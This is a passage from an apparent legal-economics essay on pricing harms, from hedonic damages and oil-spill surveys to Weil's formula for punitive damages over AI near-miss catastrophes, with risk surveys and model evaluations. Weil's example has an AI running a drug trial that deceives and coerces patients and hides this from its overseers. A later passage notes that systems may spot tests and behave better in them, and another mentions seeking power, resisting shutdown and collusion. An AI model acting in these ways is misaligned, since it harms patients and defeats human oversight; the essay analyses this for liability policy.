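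Smith drew on about 75 studies of what consumers pay for products such as smoke detectors, how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs, and the assumptions in government analyses of safety rules. From these he valued an average 31-year-old's enjoyment of life at $2.3 million in 1988 dollars. A neuropsychologist estimated that Brian had lost 66 to 83 percent of his capacity to experience life. After adjusting for the boy's age, Smith put the loss at between $2.2 million and $2.8 million.

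The trial judge, James Zagel, questioned Smith without the jury present and then excluded the testimony, partly because economists did not agree on which studies to use or what the value of a life should include. His more important reason was that the studies recorded the choices of ordinary people, who were "no more expert than are jurors on the value of life." He thought the jury would learn as much by asking a group of wise bystanders in the courtroom.

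The appeals court agreed and also doubted that the studies measured the value of life at all. Advertising and government mandates affect what people spend on air bags, and some people who want safety devices cannot afford them. A police officer may accept a dangerous job out of civic duty. Government analyses reflect elections, budgets and lobbying. The judges also noted that most people facing a robber would hand over everything in their wallets, and saw no obvious reason why that choice reveals less about the value of life than buying an air bag does.

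Zagel's main argument would also exclude real estate appraisers, who report the choices of ordinary buyers. Courts accept appraisals because the appraiser knows what those buyers paid and the jurors do not. The poor fit between Smith's studies and the case is a more serious problem. The studies covered small risks spread over many people, while the jury had to value a severe loss that one child had already suffered. The values people place on each need not be proportional, since someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of disability might refuse any sum to become disabled for certain.

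A figure for AI catastrophe would be less open to this objection, because a developer who runs a small risk of disaster imposes a small risk on many people. The other obstacles would remain, including the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

The appeals court asked only whether Zagel had abused his discretion, and did not hold that Smith's method was worthless. Another judge could have admitted the testimony and perhaps also been upheld. The testimony might not have changed the result. The jury awarded $79,000, with nothing for future disability, apparently because it believed a kindergarten teacher who said that Brian had struggled before the accident.

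Smith had succeeded earlier in the same court. *Hedonic Damages Legal Decisions from 1985* (2022), a running list of rulings on the subject, begins with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1985 case over a death, in which Judge George Leighton let Smith testify and praised the testimony. The appeals court later reversed the judgment on other grounds. In 1991, an Illinois appeals court excluded Smith's testimony from a wrongful-death case as too speculative. In 2000, the Tenth Circuit accepted a compromise that let an economist explain hedonic damages to jurors but not give them a number. In 2004, Nevada's highest court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit expert testimony on hedonic damages.

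The law firm Reed Smith (1998) wrote that judges had excluded this kind of expert evidence in many reported decisions after *Sherrod*, but that the prospect of such testimony had significantly raised tort settlements. A disputed figure can therefore cost defendants money even if many judges would exclude it, because a defendant deciding whether to settle does not know whether the judge will admit it.

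### Natural resource damages and contingent valuation

The federal Superfund law of 1980 lets government officials, acting as trustees for the public, seek damages from those responsible when hazardous substances harm wildlife, water or land. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 has similar provisions for oil spills. Some losses are easy to price. If a spill ruins a fishing season, the trustees can look up what the lost catch would have sold for.

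But people who never visit a bay may still value its existence, and economists have no purchases from which to infer that value. Contingent valuation tries to measure it with surveys. Interviewers describe a program that would prevent a certain kind of damage and ask each person whether they would vote for it if it cost their household, say, $30. By quoting different prices to different groups, economists can estimate what a typical household would pay, then multiply that by the number of households. For 100 million households, an estimate of $30 each implies a value of $3 billion.

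The Interior Department approved the method in its 1986 rules for assessing damage, and companies challenged it in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989). They argued that the surveys were speculative and little better than opinion polls, that people overstate what they would pay if they don't actually have to pay it, and that the totals depend too much on how many people the trustees decide to count.

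The D.C. Circuit rejected all of these objections. The common-law rule against speculative damages did not control, because Congress had created its own system, which called for the "best available procedures." The court thought that better questions could reduce overstatement. It treated the complaint about large totals as really a complaint about the statute, since a spill that affects many people does cause a large public loss. The court also struck down two of the department's rules because they undervalued nature. One would have limited damages to the lesser of restoration cost and lost use value. The judges pointed out that if a spill wiped out a colony of fur seals, the use value of each seal might be the $15 its pelt would fetch.

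If trustees follow the department's procedures, the statute gives their assessment a rebuttable presumption, so a court accepts the figure unless the other side proves it wrong. The companies argued that this was unfair because the official who calculates the damages also tries to collect them. The court answered that the official gains nothing personally, that the money must go toward restoring or replacing the damaged resources, and that defendants could take part before the assessment was final. It also feared "prolonged battles of experts" without the presumption.

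The agency won under deferential review, and the judges approved contingent valuation in general without examining any particular survey. The presumption gives trustees the benefit of that deference in a damages case, where they would otherwise have to prove their number from scratch. Trustees can still lose the presumption by departing from the procedures, and a defendant can try to rebut it. In 1991 a federal judge in Idaho declined to award a survey-based value for the existence of fish killed in a chemical spill, finding the survey too speculative a basis for damages.

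### The NOAA panel and the Exxon Valdez

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for oil spills, asked a panel led by two Nobel-winning economists whether the surveys were reliable enough. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) took the criticisms seriously in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. In one study, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. Defenders of the method replied that the interviewers had described 2,000 birds as well under 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent, so the two losses may have sounded equally small. In another study, a survey overestimated strawberry purchases, sometimes by 50 percent.

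The panel nevertheless concluded that a careful survey could be "the starting point" for a court assessing damages. Its main conditions were that interviewers should:

- question a random sample of people, preferably in person;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote on a program with a stated cost;
- remind people of their limited budgets and of similar places that remain undamaged;
- let people decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did;
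- wait until the public can believe that the damaged area will recover.

When it was unclear which survey design to choose, the panel preferred the one likely to give a lower value. It also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, who had to show, for example, that people offered more to prevent greater damage. This burden concerned when economists should trust a survey, whereas the statutory presumption determines who has to prove what in court. A survey could fail to meet some of the panel's conditions and still be useful.

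Two of the panel's suggestions would leave ordinary people with fewer judgments to make in a survey. The panel wanted technical experts to discount future losses, because respondents were unlikely to do so properly. It also urged the government to value a few standard oil spills of different sizes, so that respondents in later surveys could judge whether a new spill was worse than one of those. Market researchers had found that people are better at comparing values than at naming them.

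Researchers who used the method disputed parts of the panel's advice. In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues reported a survey in which people did offer more to prevent greater harm. Hanemann later defended the federal carbon values at the Minnesota hearing.

The most famous contingent valuation survey followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez disaster, in which a tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Working for Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 households across the country, asking whether they would pay a one-time tax for ships to escort tankers and prevent another such spill over the next ten years. The median household would have paid about $31, for a national total of $2.8 billion.

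The survey was careful for its time, but Arrow and colleagues criticized it for not testing how its photographs affected people. They also doubted that the value of preventing a future spill was a good measure of the harm from a past one. Exxon sponsored research highly critical of the whole method. As a result, much of the evidence on both sides came from people working for a party to the dispute.

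In October 1991, before the survey's results were published, Exxon agreed to pay the federal and state governments $900 million over ten years to settle their civil claims for damage to natural resources. That was about a third of the survey's $2.8 billion estimate. No judge or jury ruled on the estimate, and the size of the settlement does not show how much the survey influenced it.

### Why one value failed and the other got in

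Critics of both values made nearly the same objection, that an expert had merely collected the opinions of ordinary people. The objection applies more strongly to contingent valuation, because its surveys asked about taxes that nobody would have to pay, while Smith's studies recorded money that people had spent or earned. Better evidence therefore cannot explain why the surveys received better legal treatment.

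The main difference is that Congress told the Interior Department to find the best available way of measuring damage to nature, while Smith had no such statute and was asking judges to replace part of a jury's traditional role with a formula. A judge could refuse simply by deciding that the formula would not help the jury.

The statute also makes a public trustee the claimant. The trustee legally represents the millions of households that share the loss, so it can seek compensation for all of them, and it must spend the money on the damaged resource. This avoids most of the trouble the widow in *Philip Morris* had when her lawyer invoked other smokers, who might bring their own suits. It also prevents a private claimant from collecting a windfall.

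Finally, the government prescribed a method before the parties knew whom it would favor in a given case. A prescribed method can settle questions that expert evidence cannot, such as the choice of discount rate, but it can also settle them badly for claimants. The same 1989 ruling upheld the Interior Department's 10 percent discount rate, at which a $1 million loss a century from now is worth about $73 today.

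Congress did not relax every requirement. The D.C. Circuit let the department keep the traditional rules on causation. To earn the presumption, trustees also had to support a claim of biological injury with published field and laboratory studies. The court held that the statute generally excludes punitive damages for harm to natural resources, reasoning that Congress would not have asked for the best available measure of a loss if a court could then add a round sum as punishment. The law applies only once a spill has done damage, so trustees have never had to price a spill that a company narrowly avoided.

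## What a figure for AI catastrophe would have to contain

Weil wants juries to put a price on AI catastrophes that companies narrowly avoided. He has proposed a formula for dividing that price among the people an AI system did injure, and its most important term is a figure for AI catastrophe. Economists could try to estimate that figure the way they estimate the social cost of carbon, but they would have less evidence at almost every step.

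### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S, as follows:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that would be too large or too disruptive for a court to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
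- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. One hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N is $2 billion. Each patient suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm. If all the injuries are of the same kind, EP/EA is 1, and each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times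 the compensation, far above the ratio that the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm*.

The elasticities matter when a system causes different kinds of injury. Suppose that deception caused half of the $10 million of harm, with an elasticity of 1, and simple mistakes in calculating doses caused the other half, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. A deceived patient would then receive about $33 million in punitive damages, and a patient who got the wrong dose about $7 million, although each suffered $100,000 of harm. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer now gains most by preventing the injuries most closely connected to catastrophe. No one could estimate these elasticities from incident records, because they describe how precautions would change the chance of an event that has never happened.

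Weil defines CT as expected harm, but suggests that estimating it is mostly a matter of adding up the harm the system has actually done, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after such a failure. The two amounts can differ widely. Suppose that, at the time of deployment, the trial had a 10 percent chance of going wrong in this way. If the jury uses the actual harm of $10 million, the developer faced a 10 percent chance of paying $2 billion, so its expected payment was $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If the jury uses the expected harm of $1 million, each patient's share is ten times larger and the total rises to $20 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying that is an expected payment of $2 billion, which matches the risk.

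Only the calculation with expected harm achieves Weil's goal of making developers expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. But it requires the jury to estimate the probabilities of both the near miss and the catastrophe, and in this example the award is twice the size of the largest insurance policies Weil described to Filan.

A developer could not reduce its punitive damages by preventing some of the small injuries while leaving the danger of catastrophe unchanged, because the remaining plaintiffs would divide the same N. A developer that prevented every compensable injury would avoid punitive damages, since nobody could then sue.

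N is the amount a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Weil thinks evaluators may use the injury to decide which routes to catastrophe to investigate, but should not raise their probability estimates for those routes because it happened. He told Filan that a failure can still reveal what the developer should have known. Juries would struggle to apply this distinction. It also weakens Weil's argument that juries are better placed than regulators because they have seen how the system failed, since that advantage shrinks as courts exclude hindsight more strictly.

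The court must also decide which harms are too large to compensate, because only those count toward N. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper. He told Filan that courts should start near the $10 billion or so that insurers cover now, and let a developer raise the threshold by showing that it could buy more insurance. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss would add $10 million to N under a $10 billion threshold, but nothing under a $1 trillion threshold.

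### The parts compared with those of the carbon figure

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by modeling the world with and without an extra ton. The equivalent for AI would be to model the world with and without a particular system.

| Part | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One ton, the same wherever anyone emits it | One system, trained and released in a particular way |
| Causal model | Emissions, warming, economic loss | Routes from a system's abilities and behavior to a disaster |
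| Past data | Temperatures, harvests, deaths in heat waves | Small incidents and no catastrophe |
| Probability | Most important for the tail | Determines almost the whole figure |
| Size of loss | Damage functions, uncertain at high temperatures | Mostly deaths, multiplied by a value per life |
| Time horizon | Two or three centuries | Years or decades, but the loss from extinction has no end date |
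| People counted | The world or one country, including future people | Everyone alive, and possibly future generations |

Weil considers the contribution of a ton of emissions to climate risk relatively transparent, and the contribution of an AI laboratory's actions to AI risk much less so. This overstates how transparent the carbon figure is, since economists have priced a ton anywhere from $1 to $190. But a court can at least count tons, and it could not count AI releases in the same way, because a developer may update a model every few weeks while other companies modify it and sell it to their own customers. The jury would have to decide which version carried the risk and which company created it.

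Choosing the baseline is also harder for AI than for carbon. If a rival was about to release an equally dangerous system, removing one release might barely change the chance of catastrophe, and each developer could argue that it had added almost nothing. Minnesota's regulators had a similar choice between pricing the first ton and the last, but they knew that all the tons add to the same stock of gas. Two AI systems, however, might create the same danger or two separate ones.

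Climate modelers can also check parts of their work against past warming and its effects. The record for AI consists of incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and nobody knows how the number of such incidents relates to the chance of a disaster. Larger AI accidents that stop short of catastrophe would provide better data, but a court that has to set N before they happen won't have it.

Because of these differences, disputes about probability matter more for an AI catastrophe figure than disputes about the discount rate. The discount rate dominates the carbon figure because much of the harm comes generations from now. Raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent reduces the present value of a loss a century away by a factor of 120, but reduces that of a catastrophe ten years away by a factor of only 1.6. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's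 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 domain experts and general forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If both groups accepted the same value for the loss, their catastrophe figures would still differ by a factor of almost 170.

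### Surveys of the probability

Most estimates of the probability come from surveys like those Pindyck used for climate change. The best-known survey asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyzes the 1,321 answers to the general version of that question. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put a similar question to people attending a summit on existential risk, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published.

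Two other recent surveys asked about more specific outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons.

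| People asked | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0 to 70% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1%; all answers from 5 to 95% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
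| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, one of 24 risks |

The estimate depends heavily on who is asked. The safety leaders' median was five times the researchers' median, which is unsurprising for people who have chosen to work on the problem. One commenter on the leaders' survey complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and had given them memos to read in advance. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher average of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The event's organizers asked a slightly reworded version of the researchers' question more than two years later, but self-selection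 probably explains much of the difference.

A party could also change the result by choosing a different average. If a court gives every researcher's opinion equal weight, the expected loss depends on the mean of 16.2 percent, not the median of 5 percent. A minority of very worried researchers raises the mean, so the parties would argue about whether to discard outliers. That choice also changed Pindyck's carbon price.

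The Delphi study has the most demanding design, but its results are hard to convert into dollars. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's $100 billion threshold for financial loss. A 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of about $22 billion or more than $2 trillion, depending on which threshold the experts had in mind. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once. Saeri and colleagues caution that the probabilities summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

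The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave lower probabilities for a much smaller event. Their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62 percent. If such an event happened, they put the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four, which implies about a 16 percent chance of the event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The difference may arise partly because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and because the Delphi study included intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic institutions. Still, a claimant and a defendant could each cite a large, recent expert panel.

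A court also can't easily use past accuracy to decide which forecasters to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's researchers say they hope to learn from questions that resolve by 2030 whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risk.

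Language models largely agree with one another, but their answers are probably not independent evidence that could resolve the disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. A jury that treated the models as 241 extra witnesses would mostly be counting the same human opinions again. The typical estimate also rose with the model's price, from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive.

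A more basic problem is that these surveys measure the danger from AI as a whole, while N covers one developer's conduct. Weil told Filan that the jury would be estimating how risky the people who trained and deployed a system should have thought it was, not the worldwide chance of extinction. There is no accepted way to derive one system's risk from the worldwide figure. Dividing a 5 percent worldwide risk equally among 50 major releases would give each a 0.1 percent risk, but nearly all the danger could come from one of them.

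Some of the danger may not be attributable to any single developer. The Delphi experts rated competition between developers as severe, on average, as dangerous capabilities, and gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Weil accepts that tort law cannot reach much of this danger. He thinks it would not be plausible to hold Meta liable if it published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up and OpenAI then rushed out a system that did harm. An N limited to harm that courts could attribute to one developer would leave out such effects.

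### The value of the lives at stake

The probability has to be multiplied by the size of the loss, which for the worst outcomes mostly means putting a value on lives. At $13 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of about $104 billion, before counting future generations. That is equivalent to a charge of $13 for every person alive.

Weil described to Filan a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. Those risks correspond to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $13 million a life, the smaller disaster adds $1.3 billion to N and extinction adds $104 billion. If the true chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, N would fall from about $105 billion to less than $12 billion. No jury could use the evidence of a clinical trial to tell which of those two probabilities was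 right.

The $13 million is also open to dispute. It is in line with the values that American agencies use, but people in poorer countries could pay much less to reduce their risk of death. The 2010 federal carbon estimates raised a similar question about whether a dollar of damage should count equally everywhere. Weil told Filan that tort awards for death tend to be lower than the agencies' values, largely because tort law does not compensate for the value of life to the person who died. He thinks the law should change, but under current rules a defendant could argue for a lower value.

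In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much prevention is worth. At $10 million a life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though he acknowledges there is little sense that this response was optimal.

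In Jones's model, people decide how much income to give up each year to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. For the baseline, he assumes a 1 percent risk over the next decade and values a life at $10 million. Spending can eliminate at most half the risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. He gives no value to future generations. On those assumptions, it is worth spending 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes at a time.

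| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Halving the risk and halving the value of life both give 8.3 percent, because the model multiplies the two together. The same is true of N, so a defendant could halve the award by winning either argument. Economists have data on what people pay and earn in exchange for small risks of death, but Jones assumed the probability. When he ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, he drew the risk evenly from a range of 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly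 because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages depend on how well prevention works, so courts should not use them directly in a damages award. N measures the harm a developer risked, whether or not anyone could have prevented it cheaply. Brazilian claimants blurred a similar distinction when they used the cost of cutting emissions as a price for harm. The figure in Jones's calculation closest to N is $100,000 per American, or roughly $34 trillion for the whole country. That sum is for a 1 percent risk from all AI together, so a court would still need to divide it among developers.

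Future generations can easily outweigh everyone alive now. Jones values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, so counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the loss, from $104 billion to $312 billion. Counting ten such generations would multiply it by 21, to about $2.2 trillion, and a court could not use evidence about AI to decide how many to count. Discounting later generations would limit the total, but then the discount rate would matter as much as it does for carbon.

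A court could avoid this by leaving out future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They also warn that a common argument based on the long-term future would justify reducing existential risk even if this placed extreme burdens on people alive today, and that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that argument. Leaving out future people would also fit better with damages law, which normally counts only the claimant's harm, although that rule, applied strictly, would also exclude almost everyone alive today.

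Even if future generations are left out, plausible inputs produce awards that nobody could collect. At $10 million a life, N passes $10 billion once the chance of extinction exceeds about 1 in 8 million. If a release carried a 0.1 percent chance, as in the equal division of a 5 percent risk, N would be $80 trillion. A developer that expected a near miss to bankrupt it would have a strong reason not to release the system, which may be the right result, but the exact amount of the award would make little difference to its decision. Getting N right matters most for systems with a very small chance of causing a catastrophe, which is also the hardest kind of chance to estimate.

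### Model evaluations as evidence

Weil suggests estimating N by testing the system itself. For each possible route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of following it, then the probability that it would do so if it could. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system could carry out a particular attack, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would if it could, and a loss of $1 trillion if it did. That route adds $200 million to N. Weil treats the sum across routes as a lower bound, because evaluators will miss some of them. He would also have evaluators look for broader warning signs, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems.

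This approach improves on surveys because it produces evidence about the system in the case. It also splits the estimate into steps that an opposing expert can challenge one at a time, as critics can with the modules of the EPA's carbon estimate. But the result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the known routes are not too high and the routes do not overlap.

Small probabilities are difficult to measure by testing. If a system does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If a failure would cause a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss could still be as high as $3 billion. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and even that might not be enough for a system that people use billions of times.

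Those calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A system that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. If it recognized 90 percent of the tests and behaved well in all of them, only 100 of the 1,000 tests would be informative, and the upper limit on the dangerous rate would rise from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent.

The first of Weil's two probabilities, that a system is capable of causing the disaster, is also hard to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR rates tasks by how long people take to finish them. Its original results showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four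 months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A test designed for last year's systems may therefore be too easy to show what a new system can do.

Tasks without a checkable answer are harder to score. Newsroom America describes one such task, in which models designed new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. An expert who relied on such a test in court would be reporting the evaluators' opinion as well as a measurement.

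Developers also hold much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. A court could order a developer to hand over such evidence, under seal if necessary, but it could still be hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

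Weil calls estimating the risk a formidable challenge, but as he points out, every AI safety policy relies on some estimate, at least implicitly. Even the current practice of charging developers nothing for uninsurable risk is right only if that risk is negligible.

The reply is a good reason to charge something, but it helps little in choosing the amount. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action to reduce it. A regulator using such a framework could act without deciding whether the chance was 12 or 24 percent. In a damages case, the higher estimate would double N.

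## Who would set an AI figure, and how far it would bind a court

Experts disagree so much about probability that the size of an award depends mostly on who chooses the figure and whether the court must accept it. A jury, an agency, a legislature or an insurer could choose it, or a tax could replace the figure.

Suppose a court finds the developer in Weil's clinical-trial example liable for $10 million of harm. Experts on both sides agree that the catastrophe the developer risked would have cost $1 trillion, but the patients' expert puts its probability at 0.2 percent and the developer's expert at 0.002 percent. The expected loss is therefore either $2 billion or $20 million. If an official body had published a figure of $200 million for systems of this kind, the figure's effect would depend on its legal force.

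| Legal force | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury hears all three amounts and can choose any that the evidence supports |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer pays $200 million unless one side proves that another amount is more accurate |
| Floor | The developer pays at least $200 million, and the patients can try to prove more |
| Fixed amount | The developer pays $200 million, and neither side needs an expert on the risk |

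Weil's formula includes neither a presumption nor a floor. Using them for AI would extend the presumption in oil-spill law and Brazil's $5 minimum for carbon. A company that disputes the official damages for an oil spill can at least count the dead birds, but neither side in the clinical-trial case could easily prove its estimate of the probability. The presumption would therefore usually decide the amount, much as a fixed figure would.

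### A jury

Weil would leave the figure to a jury, because by the time of trial a system has failed and revealed something about its risks. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections. Punitive damages for unrealized risks would require a major change across tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that are clearly linked to catastrophic risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and would ignore much of the available information. Developers would get only a noisy signal about which precautions to take, and might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than precautions.

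In the clinical-trial case, lawyers could look like a better investment to the developer than reducing the risk. If the jury would otherwise believe the patients' expert, halving the risk would save the developer $1 billion, while persuading the jury to believe the developer's own expert would save $1.98 billion.

Weil argues that this variability is acceptable because awards only have to be right on average. If each expert convinced half of all juries, a developer would expect to pay about $1 billion. That amount gives the developer the right incentive only if it is close to the true expected loss and juries notice when the developer has made its system safer, and trials don't guarantee either condition.

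A jury's figure would also bind only the parties before it, so the next jury would have to set its own. An appeals court might overturn or reduce an award based on the high estimate, because it would far exceed the ratio to compensatory damages suggested in *State Farm*. A judge who cut the award to nine times compensation would leave $90 million, however good the evidence for $2 billion.

### An agency or expert panel

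An agency could apply one method to every developer and, as the EPA did for carbon, publish a range of figures with its assumptions. It might also have evidence that no jury would see. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments give insurers summary scores from classified national-security tests of leading models. An agency could use the same scores to support its range.

Suppose its range for the clinical-trial system is 0.005 to 0.05 percent, or $50 million to $500 million. If the court admitted the range as evidence, the jury would have a reason to distrust both sides' experts. If the court treated it as a presumption, the jury could not award an amount outside the range unless a party proved that amount, but it would still have to choose between amounts that differ by as much as a factor of ten.

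The main weakness is that the agency would know less than the companies it assessed. Trout doubts that it could close the gap, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that nearly all the relevant expertise is in the industry. Funding is also short. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that is an obvious candidate for the job.

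An agency would also have to work quickly. Minnesota's regulators took more than four years to replace their carbon values. METR originally found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would double about seven times in four years.

Pricing a few standard incidents, as the NOAA panel recommended for oil spills in 1993, would save time. A jury could then decide whether the clinical-trial deception was more or less dangerous than a standard case, such as an AI agent copying itself onto outside computers. This would be a new use for the panel's idea, and the standard prices would still depend on disputed probabilities.

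### A legislature

Legislators have the clearest authority to settle the value judgments in the figure, such as whether future generations count. They can also tell developers in advance what they will owe. Weil prefers legislation to judge-made law because courts may take too long to establish the rules. A statutory schedule of amounts would go further than the clear liability rules he asks for.

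A fixed charge of $200 million would end the experts' dispute but could still be badly wrong. It would be ten times too high if the developer's expert was right, and ten times too low if the patients' expert was right. A low minimum is easier to defend. If the law set it at $20 million, even the developer's expert would agree that the developer owed that much, and the patients could still try to prove more. The danger, as with Brazil's $5 minimum, is that the minimum becomes the usual price.

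No AI bill or law from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a price for catastrophic risk or require anyone to set one. Recent federal proposals mostly address who can sue, what developers must do and when the government can intervene.

Some proposals in Congress would make lawsuits easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. These measures might help the patients win, but they would not help the jury choose between $20 million and $2 billion.

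Other proposals are closer to ordinary regulation. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also bar states from targeting AI development for three years. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block releases, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and remedy the harm or face consequences, but Eastland notes that it did not say what the consequences would be.

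The closest thing to a price is a threshold in a bill drafted by Anthropic. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the company presented the draft in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Those numbers determine when the government can act, not how much anyone must pay. Treating the two harms as equally serious would imply a value of $20 million a life, but the drafter may not have meant to equate them.

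### Insurers and the state

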